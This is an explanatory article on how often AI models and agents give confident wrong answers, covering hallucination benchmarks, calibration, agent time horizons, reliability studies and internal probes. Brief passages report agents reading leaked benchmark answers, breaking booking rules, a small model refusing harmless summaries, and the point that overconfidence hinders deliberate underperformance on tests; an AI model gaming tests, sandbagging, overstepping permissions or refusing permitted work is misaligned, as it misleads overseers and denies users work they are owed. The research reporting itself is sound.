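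The next table shows how each developer's successive models did on this first version of the test. For GPT-5, accuracy and the hallucination rate come from Jackson and colleagues, and the share of wrong answers is calculated from those two figures. For the other models, the share of wrong answers is accuracy minus net score, using results from Artificial Analysis and, for Gemini 3 Pro, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Rounding in the published figures could shift the calculated hallucination rates by about three points.

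| AA-Omniscience, version 1 | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Anthropic: Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Google: Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 53% | 40% | 7% | 85% |
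| Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro (early 2026) | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became much more accurate and made fewer errors, but their hallucination rates rose. Aigazine, an AI news site, reported similar figures for GPT-5.4, with about 50% accuracy and an 89% hallucination rate. Anthropic's change is more striking because its models had led the first ranking by holding back answers. Claude 4.1 Opus did not fully answer a third of the questions, compared with less than a tenth for Fable 5.1.

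About 26% of the answers Fable 5.1 commits to are false, compared with 46% for Claude 4.1 Opus. But users have mostly lost the warning that the model doesn't have the right answer. In those cases, Fable 5.1 usually gives a wrong one.

Anthropic's own tests support the same conclusion. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got 60.1% of a hard question set right, up from 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, and was unsure on 12.9%. If the remaining 27% were wrong, its hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all the questions it did not get right) was about 68%.

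Between Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, accuracy hardly changed, but wrong answers fell by nearly half and abstentions and partial answers more than tripled. OpenAI's models later showed a similar change. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly that received a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or an abstention. Because that share fell by 44% and there were fewer such questions, the number of wrong answers must have fallen by at least 44%.

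The two OpenAI models both scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' combined measure of general ability, so restraint improved greatly with almost no change in general capability. This suggests that restraint does not simply follow from capability, which fits the training experiments, in which changes to rewards directly altered abstention.

### Two kinds of leader in late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and drops questions that most models had come to answer correctly. Most net scores fell as a result, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also compares results on public and private questions. The average difference across 86 models was only 0.2 points, so leaked answers probably don't explain the high scores.

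At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Those figures imply that it got roughly 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and gave partial answers or abstained on the other 37%. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it got 22% wrong. A user who switched from Carbon to Fable 5.1 would get about nine more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions.

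Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Carbon is better if the harm from a wrong answer equals the benefit of a right one, and Fable 5.1 is better if the harm is less than about half the benefit. Most people would want Carbon for a question about a drug dose.

Google's result is good evidence that a developer can make a frontier model both knowledgeable and restrained. Gemini 4 Argon, released a month before Carbon, had a hallucination rate of 4%, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of its gain in general ability scores to fewer hallucinations. However, a very low rate isn't impressive on its own, because a small model can achieve one by declining to answer nearly every question. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' September leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters.

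OpenAI's next release shows that restraint doesn't automatically keep improving. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in factual accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, with a hallucination rate of 59%. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol has a rate of 55%. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51% on an older version of the test, so the new question set could explain the apparent rise. But the hallucination rate ignores right answers, so removing a question that a model gets right leaves its rate unchanged. The change of version should therefore distort the hallucination rate less than accuracy. At best, there is no sign of further improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

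Artificial Analysis now also counts restraint towards its general ranking, which gives developers a reason to improve it. Under the rules in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the Intelligence Index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. The combination has a strange effect on a model like Fable 5.1. With 68% right and 22% wrong, it earns

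10 × 0.68 + 5 × (1 − 22/32) ≈ 8.36 points.

Suppose it then learns the answers to another 1% of the questions, all of which it used to decline. It now earns 10 × 0.69 + 5 × (1 − 22/31) ≈ 8.35 points. The model is strictly better but scores slightly lower, because the same number of errors is now a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Penalizing wrong answers as a share of all questions would avoid this.

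### Stated confidence on very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, requires the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100% along with each answer, which gives a finer warning than the yes-or-no choice to abstain. The scoring sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap, weighted by group size. Suppose a model states 90% confidence for half of its answers and 50% for the other half, and 20% of each half are right. The gaps are 70 and 30 points, and the calibration error is √((70² + 30²)/2), or about 54%.

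On Scale's leaderboard, calibration error fell from 83% for o1 to 34% for o3, then rose to 50% for GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was more accurate than o3, with an accuracy of about 25%.

Calibration error can also fall because accuracy rises, without the model getting any better at judging which of its answers are right, as with the plain-reward model that Damani and colleagues trained. HLE-Diamond, the revised 1,000-question set that now counts towards the Intelligence Index, avoids this problem by grading answers only as right or wrong, without regard to confidence.

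### Do honesty measures follow general capability?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues took a more systematic approach to finding which safety scores rise with capability. They ran dozens of models on standard capability tests and combined each model's results into one capability score, using the weighted combination that captured most of the variation. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark tracked that score. "Safetywashing" is their term for presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

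Truthfulness, measured by multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, correlated strongly with capability, at about 0.8. Lin, Hilton and Evans had earlier found the opposite, with larger models doing worse on that test. The correlation between calibration and capability depended on how calibration was measured. The Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between confidence and outcome, tracked capability very closely. Calibration error of the kind used in Humanity's Last Exam correlated only weakly with capability, at around 0.2.

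The Brier score mixes accuracy with calibration, which explains much of that difference. A perfectly calibrated model that is 60% sure of every answer has an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while an equally well-calibrated model that is 90% sure has a penalty of only 0.09 because it is more accurate. In 2024, then, more capable models scored better on measures that depended substantially on accuracy, but showed little reliable improvement on the one that separated calibration from accuracy.

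Those models are now well out of date. At the end of 2025, Jackson and colleagues made a narrower comparison, of models' net scores on AA-Omniscience with their scores on the Intelligence Index. They found that general intelligence did not reliably predict strong factual knowledge or a low hallucination rate. MiniMax M2, for example, scored high on the Intelligence Index but did badly on AA-Omniscience, while the much older Llama 3.1 405B did well. AA-Omniscience wasn't part of the index at the time, but it now makes up 15% of it, so the same comparison today would be partly circular.

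### Small models of similar size

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested four models of similar size on the same questions. One was the language model that Apple makes available to app developers on its devices, which has about 3 billion parameters. The other three were open models with 3 or 4 billion. If capability or size determined how well models recognise their limits, the four should be about equally good at it.

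| | Apple | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | Ministral-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Calibration error | 70% | 65% | 54% | 57% |
| Confident false answers, factual questions | 68% | 66% | 36% | 54% |
| Confident made-up answers, false-premise questions | 69% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| Refusals of harmless summarising tasks | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On factual questions, Apple's model gave an average confidence of 98.8% but was right less than a third of the time. Its calibration error was the worst of the four models, though Gemma's was only about 5 points lower. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that a large calibration error is partly an arithmetic result of nearly constant confidence. AUROC is more informative because it measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The four models did about equally badly on it, and no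 model's confidence was useful for identifying its wrong answers.

They differed far more on questions with a false premise, such as one about a property of something that doesn't exist. Apple's model confidently made up an answer to 69% of these, nearly ten times as often as Ministral. A general reluctance to decline doesn't explain this, because it also refused many harmless summaries. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 110 false-premise questions, but the gaps are far too large to be chance. Apple's model ran on a laptop with structured output and the others through a hosted service, which may explain some of the gaps. Even so, making a model larger clearly doesn't fix this behaviour.

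Pandey and colleagues also looked for cues a user might notice. They trained a classifier on 15 visible features of answers from Apple's model, including length and hedging words, to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones. It reached an AUROC of only 0.55. They say this model's errors are harder to spot than those of the other three models, but their AUROC for Gemma is slightly lower, at 0.54.

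Repeated sampling worked much better. Disagreement among five responses gave an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on school maths. When Pandey and colleagues made the system abstain if its samples disagreed, confident made-up answers fell from 75% to 3% in their test, and the accuracy of the answers it still gave rose from 43% to 83%. Disagreement between samples was therefore a usable warning that the model's stated confidence did not provide, though repeated sampling takes several times the computation.

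### Everyday questions and a forecast for 2025

Most of these tests are deliberately harsh. Jackson and colleagues tried candidate questions for AA-Omniscience on models from many laboratories to make sure that the final set was hard, so a 22% error rate on it doesn't mean that 22% of everyday answers are false. Models also have to answer from memory, whereas with search they could look up an uncertain answer instead of having to guess or decline.

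Search seems to help newer models more. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 35% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on a factual test without search and 55% lower on one with search. Gemini 3 Pro still had a hallucination rate of around 85% on AA-Omniscience, but users may see far fewer hallucinations when the model can check its answers.

OpenAI has also tested its models on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, with a grading model that can search the web. Aigazine gives the figures from the system card for GPT-5.2:

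| | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Errors are far rarer here than on the hard closed-book tests. They rose with GPT-5.1 before falling with GPT-5.2, so progress was uneven even on ordinary prompts. The figures don't show how many of the errors came with a warning.

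In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running the AI company Inflection, predicted that language models' hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025. He was wrong about difficult questions answered from memory. In November 2025 only four of the 40 models in The Decoder's report on AA-Omniscience gave more right answers than wrong ones. His prediction was closer for everyday prompts, where fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2's claims were incorrect at the end of that year. But a typical response contains many claims, and about one response in 17 still had a major error, which is too many to call the problem largely eliminated.

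## Agent tests: success, consistency and recognising failure

An agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone looks at the result, so it has many more chances to make a mistake than a model that answers a quiz question. It also has more chances to notice its mistakes, because it gets feedback such as error messages and the output of its own code.

### How time horizons have grown

The strongest evidence that errors become rarer with capability comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives agents the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the time people needed. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. METR estimated it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and at about 12 hours for Anthropic's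 Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The ratio between the two figures is approximate because only one of them was published after a correction that lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple model explains METR's early results fairly well. It gives an agent the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would take. Survival analysts call this chance the *hazard rate*. If T is the 50% horizon, the failure rate per minute is ln 2 ÷ T, and the success rate on a task of t minutes is

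success = 2^(−t/T).

GPT-4's failure rate is 0.693 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.2 per minute. Opus 4.6's is 0.693 ÷ 720, or about 0.001 per minute, which is roughly 200 times lower.

Opus 4.6's time horizon is much shorter than 12 hours when the required success rate is high. For 99% success, the formula gives t = 720 × log₂(1/0.99), or about 10 minutes. If the formula is right, anyone who can accept only one failure in a hundred would need to limit Opus 4.6 to tasks that take a person about 10 minutes or less.

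The real figure may be lower still. METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes. From that estimate, Ord's formula predicts 80% success on tasks of 93 minutes, but METR's measured 80% horizon was 27 minutes.

Ord has since accepted that the hazard rate is probably not constant. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, describes an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added a second parameter, k:

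success = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

With k = 1, this is the original formula. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, so the hazard is highest at the start and then declines. Agents therefore do better than the constant-hazard model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. The table applies both formulas to a 12-hour horizon, assuming that k is also 0.6 for Opus 4.6.

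| Success rate | Task length, constant hazard | Task length, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

For Opus 4.5, k = 0.6 predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, which is closer to METR's 27 minutes but still too high. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower k, nearer the human value of about 0.37, because that would explain the gap. Hamilton's estimate of k for Opus 4.5 was instead close to those for other agents, which Ord says puzzles him, though there isn't much data on any single model. METR's own curve has a different shape and fits slightly better than Hamilton's, but its 99% horizon is 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, even though much useful work needs that level of reliability.

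Failures have become rarer under either of Ord's formulas, but by very different amounts. For a one-minute task, the constant-hazard formula gives a failure rate of 18% for GPT-4 and 0.1% for Opus 4.6. With k = 0.6, the rates are about 28% and 1.3%.

Results can show a declining hazard even if agents don't become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose that an agent fails at 1% per minute on half of all tasks and at 0.1% per minute on the other half. As tasks get longer, its average success rate falls quickly at first, as it fails the harder tasks, and then more slowly. The pooled results look like a declining hazard even though neither rate changes.

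Time horizons reflect failures of every kind, including many that the agent is aware of. An agent may run out of time, report that it could not finish, or submit work it has flagged as incomplete. These all count the same in METR's curve as a confident submission that turns out to be wrong. A longer horizon is therefore good evidence of fewer failures, but it does not show how many of the remaining failures come with a warning. The number of failures people see also depends on the length of the tasks they assign. If they always give agents tasks as long as the 50% horizon, half will fail however long the horizon becomes.

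### Repeating tasks and asking for confidence

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured both success and warnings in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline by talking to a simulated customer, and succeeds if the booking database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

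Each agent attempted every task five times. After each attempt, Rabanser and colleagues showed the agent the full record of its work and asked how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that the result was correct. There are more sophisticated ways to measure confidence, but many require a model's internal probabilities, which most users of commercial models can't access. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made some of the agent's tools fail, and changed the format of its data.

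They averaged separate scores for consistency, the quality of the confidence estimates and robustness to changes into an overall reliability score. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

That headline result is hard to interpret. Most models' robustness scores were already close to the maximum, so they had little room to improve. The confidence score is based on the Brier score, which depends partly on accuracy. And an agent that always fails a task gets the same consistency score as one that always succeeds. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency is (2p − 1)², so out of five attempts, five successes or five failures give a score of 1, while three successes give 0.04. On GAIA, the least accurate agent, at 13%, had the same consistency score as the most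 accurate, at 79%.

The separate measures are more informative. *Benchmark*, the Princeton research group's results page for GAIA, gives each agent's scores. The table sorts the 15 agents by accuracy and averages their scores in groups of five.

| GAIA | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Consistency of outcomes | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five least accurate | 26% | 44% | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
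| Middle five | 44% | 28% | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Five most accurate | 72% | 16% | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The more accurate agents were much better calibrated, but higher accuracy alone can lower calibration error, as it did for the plain-reward model that Damani and colleagues trained. AUROC hardly differed between the least and most accurate groups. The most accurate agent had an AUROC of just 0.57, so its confidence barely indicated which answers were wrong.

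One agent did much better, getting 69% of the tasks right with a calibration error of 3% and an AUROC of 0.80. It is probably Claude Opus 4.5, which Rabanser and colleagues single out for its calibration on GAIA. Three other agents were more accurate, but their confidence was less informative.

On τ-bench, recent models did become better at telling their successes from their failures. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* averages the results on both tests, giving a mean AUROC of 0.60 for the five least accurate agents and 0.67 for the five most accurate. Since GAIA shows no such rise, most of it presumably comes from τ-bench. The study's appendix makes the gain look modest, though, because for most models, setting aside the τ-bench tasks on which the agent was least confident improved the success rate no more than setting tasks aside at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat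 better, and every agent was severely overconfident. With only 26 tasks, small differences between models mean little.

The faulty τ-bench tasks also matter for other studies of confidence. When Rabanser and colleagues removed them, calibration improved noticeably for many agents. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task and says it is confident looks overconfident, so errors in a benchmark can be mistaken for mistakes the agent was unaware of.

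### Errors that announce themselves

Most agents coped well when Rabanser and colleagues made their tools time out or return error messages. They coped less well when the researchers reworded instructions in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words, but kept the meaning. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, because a broken tool seems like the worse problem. But an agent is alerted when a tool breaks and not when it misreads a request. An agent that misreads a request on GAIA may follow a completely different line of web searches and still arrive at an answer that looks reasonable.

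Newer models took harmful actions less often, which supports the view that capability helps. GPT-4o checked the agents' work for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission or skipping an identity check. Averaged over both tests, the least accurate agent broke a rule on 33% of tasks, compared with 1% to 6% for the five most accurate. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. An agent that does this has probably made an arithmetic mistake without knowing it, but the study didn't examine how confident agents were when they broke rules.

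The final version of the study corrects an earlier preprint. The old formula for consistency gave a task zero unless all five outcomes were identical. Some agents could also find the GAIA answers, either in a file left accessible to them or on websites that host copies of the test. Rabanser and colleagues fixed the formula, blocked access to the answers and added newer models, and their main conclusion stayed the same.

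### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Two imperfect agents with equal accuracy can behave very differently. One may fail on the same identifiable tasks each time, so that its users can avoid giving it those tasks, while the other fails on different tasks in each run. Measuring reliability separately from capability would seem pointless if agents eventually became capable enough never to fail, because such an agent would be perfectly consistent and could claim complete confidence every time and be right. Rabanser and colleagues accept this logic but call it "practically vacuous", because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder tests as agents improve.

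This is a good answer for today's agents, but the part about harder tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because new tests are designed to be hard enough that average scores stay low. A company that uses an agent for the same job for years may well see its accuracy on that job approach 100%, leaving few failures of any kind. The answer works better for people who give their agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which they have good reason to do as time horizons grow.

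Accuracy can also make up for poor warnings, up to a point. The most accurate agent on GAIA was right on 79% of tasks and had an AUROC of 0.57, while the well-calibrated one was right on 69% and had an AUROC of 0.80. The table shows estimates of how many failures people would accept from each agent if they took back the tasks on which it was least confident and accepted the rest. The estimates assume that confidence follows bell curves of equal width for successes and failures.

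| Tasks taken back, out of 100 | Failures accepted, more accurate agent | Failures accepted, agent with better warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 32 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 50 | 9 | 6 |

Someone who accepts all of an agent's work should choose the more accurate agent, but someone who can check half of it should choose the one with better warnings. The objection is therefore strongest for cheap, routine work that nobody reviews closely, and weakest where failures are serious enough to justify a lot of checking.

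### Predicting success before and during a task

An agent that asks for help only after finishing a task may already have caused harm. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models can predict failure before they finish. The newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025.

In the first experiment, models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning so that models couldn't use it to solve a task before giving an estimate. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, although most could distinguish tasks they could solve from those they couldn't better than chance.

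Among Claude models, overconfidence shrank with each step up in general capability, and AUROC seemed to improve, but Llama and GPT models showed no trend in either. The Claude models started from worse results, however, and most still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. Capability alone can't explain a pattern that appears in only one of three families. Differences in training are a likelier cause, but the experiment didn't test for that.

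In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only those it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The model saw the results of its earlier contracts before deciding on the next one.

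By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half. Its profits rose because it now turned down the contracts it had rated as less promising all along. It had not become any better at telling which tasks it could solve. Sonnet models in general and GPT-4.5 also improved their profits mostly by accepting fewer contracts. GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even.

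All the models made roughly sensible decisions given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. They stayed above 50% even after a run of contracts in which the model had failed half the time. This suggests that when an agent makes a confident error, its stated confidence is more than a choice of words, since it also predicts what the agent will do.

The third experiment tested ten models on 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real problems in software projects. After each action, the model estimated its chance of succeeding. Barkan and colleagues expected these estimates to improve as the model learned more about the task, but for most models they did not. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident, while every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident.

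The Sonnet models' AUROC first rose and then fell below its starting value. Early on, their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, which separated those tasks from the rest. Later, it also gradually rose on tasks they would fail. Writing a patch, running some tests and tidying up usually precede success, so completing these steps may raise an agent's estimate even if the patch is wrong. Most OpenAI models became somewhat better at separating successes from failures as they worked. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones, and sometimes did worse.

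Several Sonnet models regained much of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones when Barkan and colleagues asked them to review the answers they had submitted. Similarly, Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning made models' stated confidence on factual questions more accurate. A separate review at the end of a task may therefore catch errors that the agent missed during the task, provided that all its actions can be undone.

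Better self-prediction would also remove some protection against harmful AI behaviour. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent carrying out a cyberattack risks detection each time it fails, so overconfidence currently limits the harm it can do. Overconfidence also makes it harder for an AI to deliberately score below its true ability on a test without raising suspicion, because doing so requires knowing which questions it could have answered.

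### Mistakes that carry through a long run

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) counted steps instead of minutes. Mittal tested nine models, six open ones with 1.2 to 671 billion parameters and three small commercial ones. None is a frontier model from 2026. The four tasks are artificial, so a program can check every answer exactly. In one, the agent keeps track of account balances through a series of operations. In the most realistic, it follows a hidden chain of locations and has to inspect each one to find the next.

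If each step succeeds independently with probability r, a task with H steps succeeds with probability r^H. At r = 0.95, an agent completes 66% of eight-step tasks, 44% of sixteen-step tasks and fewer than 1% of hundred-step tasks. This formula restates Ord's constant hazard, and it fitted better than the two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

On the hidden chain, seven of the nine models succeeded every time at two steps, but the best success rate at sixteen steps was 33%. That rate came from a model with 7 billion parameters that succeeded only 7% of the time at four steps. The published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs and is rather imprecise.

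Larger open models tended to be more reliable per step, but the correlation with the logarithm of size was only 0.36, so size accounts for about 13% of the variation. The comparison mixes models from different developers and generations, which would weaken any effect of size. Still, it provides little evidence that making models larger will reliably let them complete longer tasks.

Mittal also reports that the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third, and concludes that the hazard rises during a task. This need not contradict Hamilton, because the two measured different things. Mittal found that agents rarely recover from an error. If an agent records a wrong balance at step 5, its later balances will be wrong too, without any new errors. The share of correct steps would then fall over time even if the chance of a new error stayed constant.

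The study's forecasts for longer tasks also need to be read with care. It gives an average r of 0.61 and projects 42% success at eight steps, but 0.61^8 is about 2%. The projection may average over models and tasks with very different values of r. In that case, average success would fall more slowly with task length than it would for a single agent with the average r. Pooling easy and hard tasks can make METR's hazard appear to fall for the same reason.

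The agent's odds of success fell faster with the number of steps when its history was shortened. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds by about 0.64 when the agent could see its full history, and by about 0.50 when it saw only recent steps and a summary. Mittal infers that the decline comes from the number of steps rather than the length of the text. But shortening the history also removed the agent's record of its earlier work, so the result is better evidence that agents need that record than that long histories do no harm.

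Some errors were easy to detect. In 21% of runs, the agent produced at least one output that the surrounding program could not read as a valid action. Most other errors looked normal at the time and became visible only when the final answer was wrong. Mittal did not ask the models for their confidence, so the study doesn't show whether they recognised these errors. Mittal recommends checking individual steps wherever there is an easy test.

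Such checks could greatly improve success rates. If a check catches 80% of the slips made by the agent with r = 0.95 and makes it repeat those steps, its success rate on a hundred-step task rises from under 1% to about 35%. The agent could also do the checking itself by testing its work. An agent that completes tasks of several hours has probably corrected many of its mistakes, so longer horizons are indirect evidence that agents have become better at noticing errors while they work. But the errors left in their finished work are the ones those checks did not catch. That may be why the most accurate agents on GAIA made far fewer errors than the least accurate, yet were no better at saying which of their answers were wrong.

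## Evidence from inside models: is the error unknown to the model?

When an agent reports high confidence in a task it has failed, its internal activity may still contain signs of the failure. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the agent "knows" whatever a probe can read from that activity.

### How a probe works

As a language model processes each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. To build a probe for correctness, researchers have the model answer many questions, record the hidden state at a chosen point in each answer, and label the answers right or wrong. They then fit a simple classifier, usually of the form

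probability of error = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b).

The h's are the numbers in the hidden state, the w's are the weights the probe learns, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model itself does not change. Researchers then test the probe on new questions and report its AUROC.

*Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (Duan, Yang and Tam, early 2024) reported that the hidden states of LLaMA models differed between genuine and fabricated answers. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) then tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets, and found that a probe's performance depends heavily on where in the answer it reads. If a model writes that the capital of Connecticut is Hartford, the signal is strongest at the word "Hartford". The table gives AUROCs for one of the models, Mistral-7b-instruct.

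| Source of the warning | Trivia | Common sense | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Model's own rating of its answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe at the end of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it usually beat chance but rarely did better than the model's output probabilities alone. Probes transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. These models therefore seem to have no single internal signal for error, and a probe trained on trivia could well fail to detect errors in prescriptions.

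Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. A probe applied to the hidden states of one answer could identify questions on which the model's answers would vary widely (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90). It was much worse at identifying those on which the model would keep repeating one wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). Repeated sampling cannot expose these consistent errors either, so they are the best candidates for errors unknown to the model.

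### Confident text and internal doubt

All four of those models are old. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) looked for hidden signs of error in models that write out their reasoning on maths problems. On average, Qwen2.5-3B rated its confidence at 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. Its stated confidence distinguished right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.95 for a probe. For about 65% of its wrong solutions, the model stated high confidence while the probe gave a high error score.

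In a smaller sample, the probe did almost as well after the first step of reasoning (0.79) as at the end (0.80). Yuan and colleagues interpret this as early awareness of the error. But a solution often has no error yet after one step, so the probe may only be detecting that the problem is hard.

Yuan and colleagues could not use the signal to correct the errors. Pushing the hidden states away from the "error" direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and having the model retry its solutions lowered it by 3. Picking the attempt with the lowest error score did worse than taking a majority vote. The signal is still useful for flagging answers for a person to check.

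### Knowing that a question is hard

Much of a probe's success could come from detecting how hard a question is. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. A probe that detects only whether a question is hard would have an AUROC of 0.81. Its output would still give users a reason for caution, but they could not use it to identify which answers to hard questions were wrong.

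Several studies suggest that this accounts for much of the signal. *No Answer Needed* (2025) predicts correctness from hidden states recorded before the model starts its answer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), such states correlated much more strongly with how hard humans find a problem (rank correlation 0.83 to 0.87) than with the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). Hidden states may also add little to what an outside observer can see. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), combining them with information from the models' outputs raised the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.06.

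A stricter test compares right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average error score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones to the same problems. For the 14B model, the averages were closer, at 0.50 and 0.45. For a small reasoning model, right solutions had the higher average, though only 14 problems had both right and wrong solutions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, across questions, features of the question predicted correctness about as well as hidden states did, but that hidden states still carried a signal about which of two answers to the same question was right. Orgad and colleagues had a similar result when they used a probe to choose among a model's 30 answers to a question. In some cases, this raised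 accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer.

So difficulty explains a lot of the signal but probably not all of it. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes another way to separate difficulty from a model's private knowledge of its errors, by training a second probe on a different model's hidden states for the same question. Any model's hidden states can reflect that a question is obscure, so only how much better the model's own hidden states predict its errors would count as private knowledge.

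Even a signal specific to the answer may not indicate whether the answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states "mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness". If that is right, a probe would have trouble distinguishing a false date that a model recalls firmly from a true one.

### Familiar names that switch off a refusal

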